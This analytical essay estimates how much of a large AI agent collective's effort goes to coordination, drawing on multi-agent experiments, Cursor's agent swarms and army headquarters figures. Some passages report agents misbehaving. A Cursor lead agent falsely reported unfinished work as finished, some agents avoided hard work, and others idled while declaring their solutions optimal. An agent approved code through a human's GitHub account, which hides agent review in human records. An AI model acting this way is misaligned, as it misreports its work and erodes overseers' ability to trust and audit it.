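In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents that debated each other read 10 to 45 times as many tokens for each independent opinion as agents that reviewed their own work, and were not significantly more accurate. Using stronger models did not raise the limit on how many independent opinions a group of copies can provide. The limit was lower for a model with 32 billion weights than for one with 7 billion, and copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed almost as closely. Mixing models from three developers raised the limit from 1.8 to 2.9 on mathematics problems.

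Only one of these experiments used a team close to the size of an army battalion. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran teams of 8 to 512 agents on programming, planning and question-answering tasks that grew with the team. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions, which they classified as handing out subtasks, revising a claim, contradicting a claim, or merging several claims into one result.

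As teams grew, they argued and delegated more but merged relatively little. According to the fitted curves, the largest chain of activity grew about 34-fold between 8 and 512 agents, while the largest merge grew about sixfold. The measure of how much activity ended in a merge fell from 0.21 in short chains in small teams to 0.07 in the longest chains in teams of 512. Success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68 percent of the most intense runs failed. The work also became more concentrated, with the busiest tenth of the active agents doing up to about a third of it.

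Those large teams apparently merged their results too rarely. When Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that forced a merge whenever a chain had branched much faster than it had combined its results, success rose, most of all where the imbalance had been worst. Cutting merges to save tokens would therefore have been a mistake for these teams. The models were small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones might merge more without prompting.

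### Newer models and longer jobs

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), which used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from most to least capable. The main test had 200 tasks. In each, an agent received a program that it could run but not look inside, along with its manual, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. The simplest programs were small command-line tools, and the hardest included the software that runs the PHP programming language.

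Teams beat a single agent on these tasks, which the 45 percent rule would not predict for such strong models, though the gains were largest on the easy tasks. Teams also cost three to seven times as much. If the single agent's spending is counted as the work itself, the tail is 67 to 86 percent of the team's spending, about the same as in the older experiments. This overstates the tail, because part of the extra money bought better programs.

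The teams were also slower, taking about 3.5 times as long as one agent when the lead agent waited for its four or five workers. Letting the lead keep working in the meantime cut this to 1.4 times but lowered the score by about six points, because the lead often used unfinished results or ended the job before its workers were done. When the lead was told to collect every report first, the score recovered but most of the delay returned.

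Samway and colleagues then varied which stage of the job the lead could delegate. The best choice was planning, which here meant running the original program in many ways to find out what it did. A lead that delegated only planning, then wrote and tested the code itself, scored as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Delegating every stage took 2.4 times as many delegation calls.

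Adding planners kept helping as the team grew, but adding programmers or testers stopped helping beyond four. More programmers split the code into more files for the lead to fit together, and more testers found little that was new. Planners, the equivalent of an army's scouts, were the most valuable helpers. They could also run on a cheaper model. A Sol lead with Luna planners got 47.5 percent of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9 percent of the additional cost. A team of 17 built on these lessons scored within 1.4 points of a team of five strong models and cost 70 percent less. Using Luna for the programmers, however, lowered the score below that of Sol working alone.

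The ranking depended on the task. Dividing the programming among the agents worked best on a smaller test that gave them a skeleton of the program, with its files and functions laid out, so the planning was already done.

### Jobs that one agent could do alone

Nearly all of these experiments use jobs that one agent can finish, which biases them against teams. An infantry company would also look wasteful next to a single soldier if the task were to guard one door. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested this case deliberately, pairing 11 models from seven developers on problems that each could handle alone. The penalty for pairing varied with the task and the partner, and in mixed pairs it fell mostly on the stronger model.

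*PACE* (2026) compared a team of debating agents with a single model that used the same number of tokens to answer each question many times and take a vote. On hard multiple-choice questions, a debate used 19,571 tokens, enough for about 22 separate answers, and scored 1.5 percentage points below the vote, a difference that could easily be chance. When each agent saw only part of the evidence, debate beat the vote by about 7 points. A more cautious estimate of how well voting would have done with as many tokens cut the advantage to 3.5 points, which could also be chance. The model was small, with 8 billion weights, but the result makes sense. When no agent can see everything, exchanging information is part of the task, so it shouldn't all be counted as overhead.

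A large enough job has this property automatically, because no agent can take in all of it at once. A single agent can't finish such a job, so there is no single-agent score for comparison, and the evidence comes from people who have tried these jobs.

### Hundreds of agents on one project

In late 2025 and early 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had agents build a web browser from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several ways of organising the agents that failed before one worked. Lin is unusually frank about the failures, although Cursor sells products based on the result.

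Lin first gave all the agents equal rank. They shared a file that listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty of them spent most of their time waiting and got through only as much work as two or three. That is a tail of 85 to 90 percent, but waiting hardly appears in a token count. Removing the lock reduced the waiting but left a problem that Lin considered deeper. With nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and the project made little progress.

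Dividing the agents by rank solved most of these problems. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to continue. Lin then replaced the separate planner and judge with one lead agent that had nearly all of their duties. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that it had finished when it had not. Lin concluded that the lead agent had too many roles at once.

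In the final design, the top planner does no programming. It assigns parts of the project to subplanners, which can appoint subplanners of their own. Each worker has a private copy of the code, doesn't communicate with other workers, and sends one written report to the planner that gave it the task. The report covers what the worker did and any concerns or surprises. This structure is close to a textbook chain of command. Lin reached it by trial and error, after finding that several ideas borrowed from human organisations didn't suit agents.

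Lin at first included a central "integrator" that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed it because it held up hundreds of workers. Lin also stopped requiring every change to be correct, because a single small mistake would halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. It worked better to allow a small, steady rate of errors and do a final clean-up before release.

The system ran for a week and made up to 1,000 code changes an hour. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Lin told him about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, though Lin wrote that most runs used several hundred. Over the week the agents used their tools about 10 million times, or at least 60 times per code change. Lin reports that useful token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but this doesn't show that finished work did. The browser had known faults and was never meant for public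 use.

### The planners' share

Cursor later tested a rebuilt system against the old one by having agents write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents could not see the original code or the tests used to judge the result. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, every version of the new system eventually passed all the tests.

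The old system shows that coordination can fail even when headquarters doesn't grow. Using the same model as the new system, Grok 4.5, it made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many. It also had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new system. In the most contested file, 1,173 agents produced 7,771 conflicts. Separate planners also invented the same component several times without knowing it. A count by role would have classed nearly all of this wasted effort as tooth, because workers did it.

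The new system records design decisions in shared documents that the code must refer to, and a neutral agent settles each conflict. This restores the integrator's job without sending all work through one agent. Cursor also wrote its own software for tracking changes, because Git, the standard tool, makes agents wait for one another to release locks. Several reviewers examine each piece of work, and none of them caught every fault alone. One sees everything the worker did, another only the result, and a third only the surrounding code.

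Workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run and more than 90 percent in most, leaving less than a tenth for planners in those runs. The workers' share of the cost was sometimes very different.

| Planner and worker | Total cost | Workers' cost | Rest of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 | $9,373 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 | $411 | 69% |

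Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own cheap model. The planners' share of the bill rose from 11 to 69 percent mainly because the workers became much cheaper, and the project cost an eighth as much. An organisation that spends a larger share of its money on planning can therefore be more efficient, if its planners make cheap workers usable. The GPT-5.5 run is a better guide to how much computing went to planning, because planners and workers used the same model at the same price.

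The 11 percent is a lower bound on coordination. The Decoder's figures divide the tokens only between planners and workers, so they include merging and reviewing in those two categories. Workers also read their instructions, wrote reports and fixed damage done by other workers. The job also suited a swarm, because it had a complete manual to divide among the planners and many exact right answers.

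### Reading the same text again

Neither Lin nor The Decoder gives a figure for how much of the effort went on re-reading, but it is large because a language model processes everything in its context again at every step: the instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier steps. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, a 2026 study that tested Claude Opus 4.8 among other models, combines tokens into one measure of cost. It counts each token the model reads for the first time as 1, each token it re-reads from the provider's cache as 0.1 and each token it writes as 5.

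Suppose an agent has a 20,000-token briefing and needs 50 steps, reading 1,500 new tokens and writing 500 at each step. Alternatively, five agents could each get the same briefing and do ten of the steps.

| | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read for the first time | 95,000 | 175,000 |
| Tokens read again | 3,430,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Tokens written | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Combined cost | 563,000 | 435,000 |

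For the single agent, re-reading makes up 97 percent of the tokens and 61 percent of the cost. Its context gets longer with every step, so later steps cost more than early ones. The five agents must each read the briefing, but each keeps a short history, so the team costs 23 percent less. Cursor likewise says its swarms help mostly by keeping each agent's context small. The saving assumes that the job divides cleanly and that dividing it is free. If a planner had to write the 20,000-token briefing, that alone would cost 100,000 of the 128,000 units saved.

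Token counts are a poor measure of an agent team's tail. A single agent already uses nearly all its tokens for re-reading, and a team can use more tokens for coordination but fewer in total. But Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2025 that an agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those figures, a team would use nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, though Anthropic's teams were doing research that one agent would have covered less thoroughly.

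### Which roles appear elsewhere

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in groups, summarizes other developers' reports, including one from Anthropic about a team of agents given only a way to send messages. When the team translated mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, about a dozen agents became deputies between the leader and the rest. The same model kept a flat structure when the job was to build a store of knowledge. The agents could apparently add a layer of command when the work called for one, which suggests that the size of the tail depends more on the task than on the number of agents.

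The Chinese developer Moonshot lets its Kimi models split a task among as many as 300 subagents, up from 100 in an earlier version. Anthropic warns in its guide to agent teams that token use rises in proportion to the number of agents and that the benefit of adding agents shrinks beyond a handful. Both approaches can be right, because a swarm looking up 300 separate facts needs far less coordination than five agents changing one program.

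Large jobs don't always need large teams either. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. In a translation, the existing program serves as an exact plan, so agents can skip most of the planning that Samway and colleagues found so valuable.

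Nearly all of these counts leave out human supervisors. The technical lead of a three-person engineering team at a financial startup describes in *Who Approved This?* (2026) how the team works with many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An orchestrator session keeps the list of active work, writes briefings and merges the results. A project-management session reviews code and drafts messages for the technical lead. Each of the other sessions is responsible for one feature and starts short-lived workers for single steps. Even in this small company, two of the four roles, orchestration and project management, are tail.

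None of the agents had its own account on GitHub, where the team keeps its code. The project-management session approved the engineers' work through the technical lead's account, after a review by the model. Anyone using GitHub's records to measure how much reviewing people did at this company would count an agent's approvals as a person's.

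## Estimating the share for a very large AI collective

Suppose a million copies of one model work together on a single large job, such as writing an operating system. The tail includes the copies that assign tasks or check results, as well as the effort the other copies spend on instructions and messages while doing the work.

This estimate of the tail's share assumes that every copy uses the same amount of computing, so a tenth of the copies uses a tenth of the computing. It leaves out electricity, cooling and failed chips because they depend on the data centre. It also leaves out waiting, which uses little computing, and duplicated or misdirected work, which any count would class as tooth.

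Samway and colleagues say the next research question is how to manage thousands or even millions of agents. Published measurements cover far fewer than a million copies, so an estimate has to come from armies, the arithmetic of hierarchies and experiments on much smaller teams.

### An army without its supply troops

An AI collective needs almost none of an army's logistics or life support. Removing the troops who provide them leaves headquarters and combat troops, and McGrath gives headcounts for both.

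| Force | Combat troops | Headquarters troops | Headquarters as a share of the two | Headquarters as a share of all soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 984,116 | 153,805 | 14% | 8% |
| Europe, 1945 | 828,402 | 349,320 | 30% | 16% |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 115,581 | 86,135 | 43% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 113,820 | 96,801 | 46% | 30% |
| West Germany, 1974 | 51,170 | 70,455 | 58% | 38% |
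| Gulf, 1991 | 99,781 | 94,545 | 49% | 28% |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 2005 | 56,459 | 39,903 | 41% | 24% |

Adding contractors to the 2005 figures does not change the fourth column, because McGrath counted none of them as combat or headquarters troops. By this method, between 140,000 and 580,000 of the million copies would work in headquarters.

That is probably too many, because some of these headquarters, such as truck battalion staffs, directed the supply units that the calculation removed. McGrath does not say how many headquarters troops directed supply units, but suppose headquarters served fighters and supporters in proportion to their numbers. In the Gulf, fighters were 42 percent of the people outside headquarters, so 42 percent of the headquarters troops, or about 39,500, would remain. They would make up 28 percent of the reduced force, the same share that headquarters troops had of the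 whole force. The share is also unchanged in every other row, so the last column is the better guide. Its average since 1945 is about 27 percent, compared with 44 percent for the column beside it.

Even 27 percent may be too high. McGrath's headquarters category includes most signal and military intelligence units, as well as headquarters guards. Software can deliver messages without signallers, and for many AI collectives much intelligence work, such as searching and reading, would be part of the task itself. Nearly half of the people in the division headquarters planned in 2005 belonged to its support battalion. If every headquarters could cut the same proportion of its people, the 27 percent would fall to about 16.

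On the other hand, the count omits captains and sergeants, and the time that ordinary soldiers spend giving reports and listening to orders. If fighters spent a tenth of their time that way, the share would rise from 27 to 34 percent.

### A chain of command with checkers

If each manager oversees *s* others (the span of control), managers make up about 1/*s* of a group of any size. That is 5 percent for a span of 20, 12.5 percent for eight and 25 percent for four. Besides managers, the group needs members to check the work.

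The number of checkers is a matter of judgement. Five for every 100 workers might be enough where a program can test most results. Fifteen would suit work that another copy reads through once, and 50 would allow several copies to review each piece, as in Cursor's rebuilt system. With a span of 20 and five checkers, managers and checkers together make up 9 percent of the collective. The share is 23 percent with a span of eight and 15 checkers, and 45 percent with a span of four and 50 checkers.

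### What small teams suggest

Kim and colleagues measured overheads of 58, 263, 285 and 515 percent for their four kinds of team, which are equal to tail shares of 37, 72, 74 and 84 percent. At those shares, a collective of a million copies would have between 160,000 and 630,000 left for the task.

These shares are a poor guide to a large job, because the experiments count any effort beyond what one agent would need as overhead. If a job takes one agent seven turns, then a million agents taking one turn each would have an overhead of about 14 million percent, even if they never exchanged a message. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their teams predicts about 60,000 turns per agent for a million agents, but they tested teams of no more than nine. They leave open whether much larger groups would organise themselves usefully or be overwhelmed by communication.

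The jobs were also tiny. The orchestrated teams sent about one message for every 440 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Those agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, about a hundredth of the orchestrated teams' rate.

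The closest published measurement of a coordination share is in *Avalon-M1*, which reports on teams of copies of a model trained together on long jobs. In each team, a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, and all of them share files and a message board. *Avalon-M1* measures the share of the agents' working time, excluding time spent waiting, that went to messages, shared documents, hiring and reading one another's work across 15 software projects and six betting simulations.

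Coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist, 27 percent with up to four and 30 percent with up to eight. A formula for a hierarchy fits these figures well, while one in which every agent talks to every other fits worse than a flat line. The hierarchy formula gives a team of *n* agents a coordination share of 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *c*, the fraction of an agent's time that each link takes, is about 0.16. This share levels off near 32 percent, so a million agents would spend hardly more of their time on coordination than nine agents would.

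The 32 percent figure may not apply to a collective of a million, because the teams did not behave as the formula describes. In a hierarchy, the links run through managers, but specialists spent only 1 to 3 percent of their time dealing with the chief executive. In teams with a budget of five to eight specialists, the time specialists spent dealing with each other rose during training to about 12 percent, roughly twice the figure for teams with a budget of two. If contact between colleagues keeps growing with team size, the share will not level off.

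The level is also uncertain. If reading and writing shared documents counts as ordinary work, the average share per agent falls from 21 to 12.5 percent. Reducing the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it from 32 to about 19 percent.

### Three cases for a million copies

The three cases combine managers, checkers and the effort workers spend on coordination. If each worker spends a fraction *w* of its effort on coordination and there are *v* checkers per worker, the fraction of the collective's effort left for the task is (1 − *w*) / (1 + 1/(*s* − 1) + *v*).

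| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates per manager | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Checkers per 100 workers | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Share of a worker's effort spent on coordination | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Tail's share of all effort | 11% | 30% | 62% |
| Tooth-to-tail ratio | 1 to 0.13 | 1 to 0.44 | 1 to 1.6 |
| Copies' worth of effort left for the task | 889,000 | 696,000 | 382,000 |

In the middle case, the collective has about 773,500 workers, 110,500 managers and 116,000 checkers. The workers spend a tenth of their effort on briefings, messages and reports. That takes the equivalent of about 77,000 copies and leaves about 696,000 for the work itself.

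The worker's 10 percent is roughly the share of a 200,000-token job that a 20,000-token briefing uses. The high figure of 30 percent comes from Avalon-M1's software teams with a lead engineer, where the other specialists spent 31 percent of their actions on coordination. The low figure of 2 percent assumes short instructions and few messages. By the end of training, 26 percent of the specialists that Avalon-M1's teams hired had reviewing roles, or about 35 for every 100 others, which is between the middle and high cases for checkers.

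The middle case is consistent with the average army since 1945 and with Avalon-M1's largest teams. This is only weak support for the estimate, because slightly different allowances would have given 20 or 40 percent.

### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the middle case and changing one number at a time gives these results.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Tail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
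| Subordinates per manager | 4 | 20 | 39% to 25% |
| Checkers per 100 workers | 5 | 50 | 25% to 45% |
| Worker's effort on coordination | 2% | 30% | 24% to 46% |

The span of control affects the estimated share least, though it is the easiest factor to calculate. Checking and the workers' own coordination each change the share by more than 20 percentage points.

All three cases also assume that a worker in a collective of a million spends no more effort on coordination than a worker in a team of ten, and this assumption matters more than any of the numbers in the table. On Wikipedia, discussion per contributor doubles with every tenfold increase in contributors. If copies followed the same pattern and spent 10 percent of their effort on coordination in a group of ten, they would spend 20 percent in a group of 100 and 40 percent in a group of 1,000. In a group of about 21,000, coordination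 would take all their effort.

A calculation from OpenAI's figures shows that a large group that sends many messages can keep their share of its costs small only if few members read each one. Suppose each of the 2.7 million messages was 500 tokens long, and that reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. If ten agents read each message, the messages took about 3 percent of the combined cost of writing all the tokens and reading the messages. The share is 18 percent with 100 readers, 68 percent with 1,000, and 95 percent with all 10,000. OpenAI gives neither the length of the messages nor the number of readers, and the calculation ignores everything else the agents read.

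OpenAI kept communication within groups and used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts. This is roughly what an army headquarters does when it summarises reports from its divisions.

Other developers limit reading by having agents look things up in a shared store when they need them. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor scaling of agent teams partly to a reading burden that grows with team size. Its system, which coordinates through a shared medium, kept improving up to 128 agents and used less computing than designs based on messages or a central coordinator. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A collective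 of a million copies would be a thousand times larger. A shared store saves effort only if each copy can find what it needs without reading much else.

### Separable and tightly linked work

The low case suits work that splits into nearly independent parts, and even 11 percent may be too much for some of it. In *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents searched for better programs, for example by making a piece of code run in fewer processor cycles. A coordinating agent assigned each worker an experiment, and a separate program scored the results. The coordinator used 0.24 to 0.51 percent of the tokens and 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the money spent on the model. At half a percent of tokens, directing a million copies would take the equivalent of about 5,000 copies.

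The coordinator in a rival system used between 8.4 and 10.7 percent of the tokens. Its share probably differed from the Advisor's largely because it kept one long session going, while the Advisor started afresh each round from a summary. So even for similar work, a coordinator's design can change its share of tokens twentyfold.

A headquarters this small is not always a sign of efficiency. In another rival system, agents chose their own experiments. One run used a billion tokens but made its last improvement after 231 million. In 98 percent of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents took no action because they kept declaring their solutions optimal. A count by role would show no tail here, even though more than three quarters of the tokens produced no improvement.

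Tightly linked work is closer to the high case. In a large program, a change to one part can break others, so workers need to know what their neighbours are doing and checkers have to test the parts together. Most large jobs mix both kinds of work. If a collective spends 90 percent of its effort on separable parts at the low rate and 10 percent on linked parts at the high rate, the tail takes 16 percent. If the proportions are reversed, it takes 57 percent. The mix of work therefore affects the estimate more than any single number in the middle case does.

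A collective can change this mix by deciding early how the parts will fit together, as Cursor's planners do when they record design decisions in shared documents. This planning adds to the tail at the start but lets workers work independently later. When nobody can divide the work that way, a smaller team is usually more sensible, so the high case may describe collectives that few people would want to run.

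### Published estimates side by side

| Measurement | Size of group | What counts as tail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' Advisor | One coordinator and parallel workers | The coordinator's tokens | 0.24–0.51% |
| Rival system tested by Zhang and colleagues | One coordinator and parallel workers | The coordinator's tokens | 8.4–10.7% |
| Cursor | Up to hundreds of agents or more | Planners' tokens | under 10% in most runs |
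| Avalon-M1 | Up to nine | Time spent on messages and shared documents | 12–30% |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to four in the main comparison | All turns beyond a single agent's | 37–84% |

The shares in the table range from under 1 percent to 84 percent, mostly because the definitions differ. Only the last two rows count the coordination that workers do, and the last row also counts repeated work and anything else a single agent would not have done.

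Avalon-M1 also shows why a count by role can mislead. Lead engineers spent only 6.5 percent of their actions on coordination, against 31 percent for the other specialists, because the leads wrote most of the code while the others sent them work and read what the leads had done. Treating the leads as managers and everyone else as workers would count much of the coding as tail and much of the coordination as tooth.

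The measured share is also not necessarily the best one. Avalon-M1's teams of five to eight specialists did best when coordination took 15 to 20 percent of their time, though the effect was small and teams with harder problems may have coordinated more. By that standard, the middle case is slightly wasteful.

### Mistakes in using these figures

Overhead is support and coordination effort as a percentage of useful effort, while share is that effort as a percentage of the total. With an overhead of 58 percent, a million copies do 633,000 copies' worth of useful work. Subtracting 58 percent from the total would wrongly give 420,000, and subtracting an overhead of 285 percent would give a negative number. The middle case's 30 percent share is an overhead of 44 percent.

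Whether checking belongs in the tail depends on the job. For a mathematical proof, checking is much of what the customer wants. If the checkers count as tooth, the tail falls from 11 to 7 percent in the low case, from 30 to 19 percent in the middle case, and from 62 to 35 percent in the high case.

Communication can also be worth far more than the computing it uses. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles, and set them unfamiliar problems from the ARC-AGI-3 test. A communicating team solved as many problems as a group of separate agents four times its size. Even if communicating had quadrupled the computing each agent used, so that three quarters of the team's effort was tail, the team would have solved as many problems as separate agents using the same total computing. Park and colleagues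 add that separate agents may do better when computing is scarce or progress is hard to measure.

Lost time is a separate problem from overhead. When Zhang and colleagues went from one worker to 15, the same work finished only 6.6 to 7.3 times as fast. Counting the shortfall as overhead would put more than half of the team's effort in the tail, but the Advisor used about half a percent of the tokens. Waiting workers use little computing power, because a chip can usually serve another copy in the meantime.

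Estimates of diminishing returns cover more than coordination. A discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the example of a company with 50 times as many AI workers. If useful effort grows as the number of workers to the power 0.4, which the discussion calls a strong penalty, the company works only about five times as fast. That is about 90 percent less than a 50-fold speedup, but the loss includes duplicated ideas and badly chosen projects as well as meetings. Deducting another 30 percent for coordination would count some of the same losses twice.

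Extended to a million copies, the same exponent would make them worth about 250. Nobody has tested it at anything like that size.
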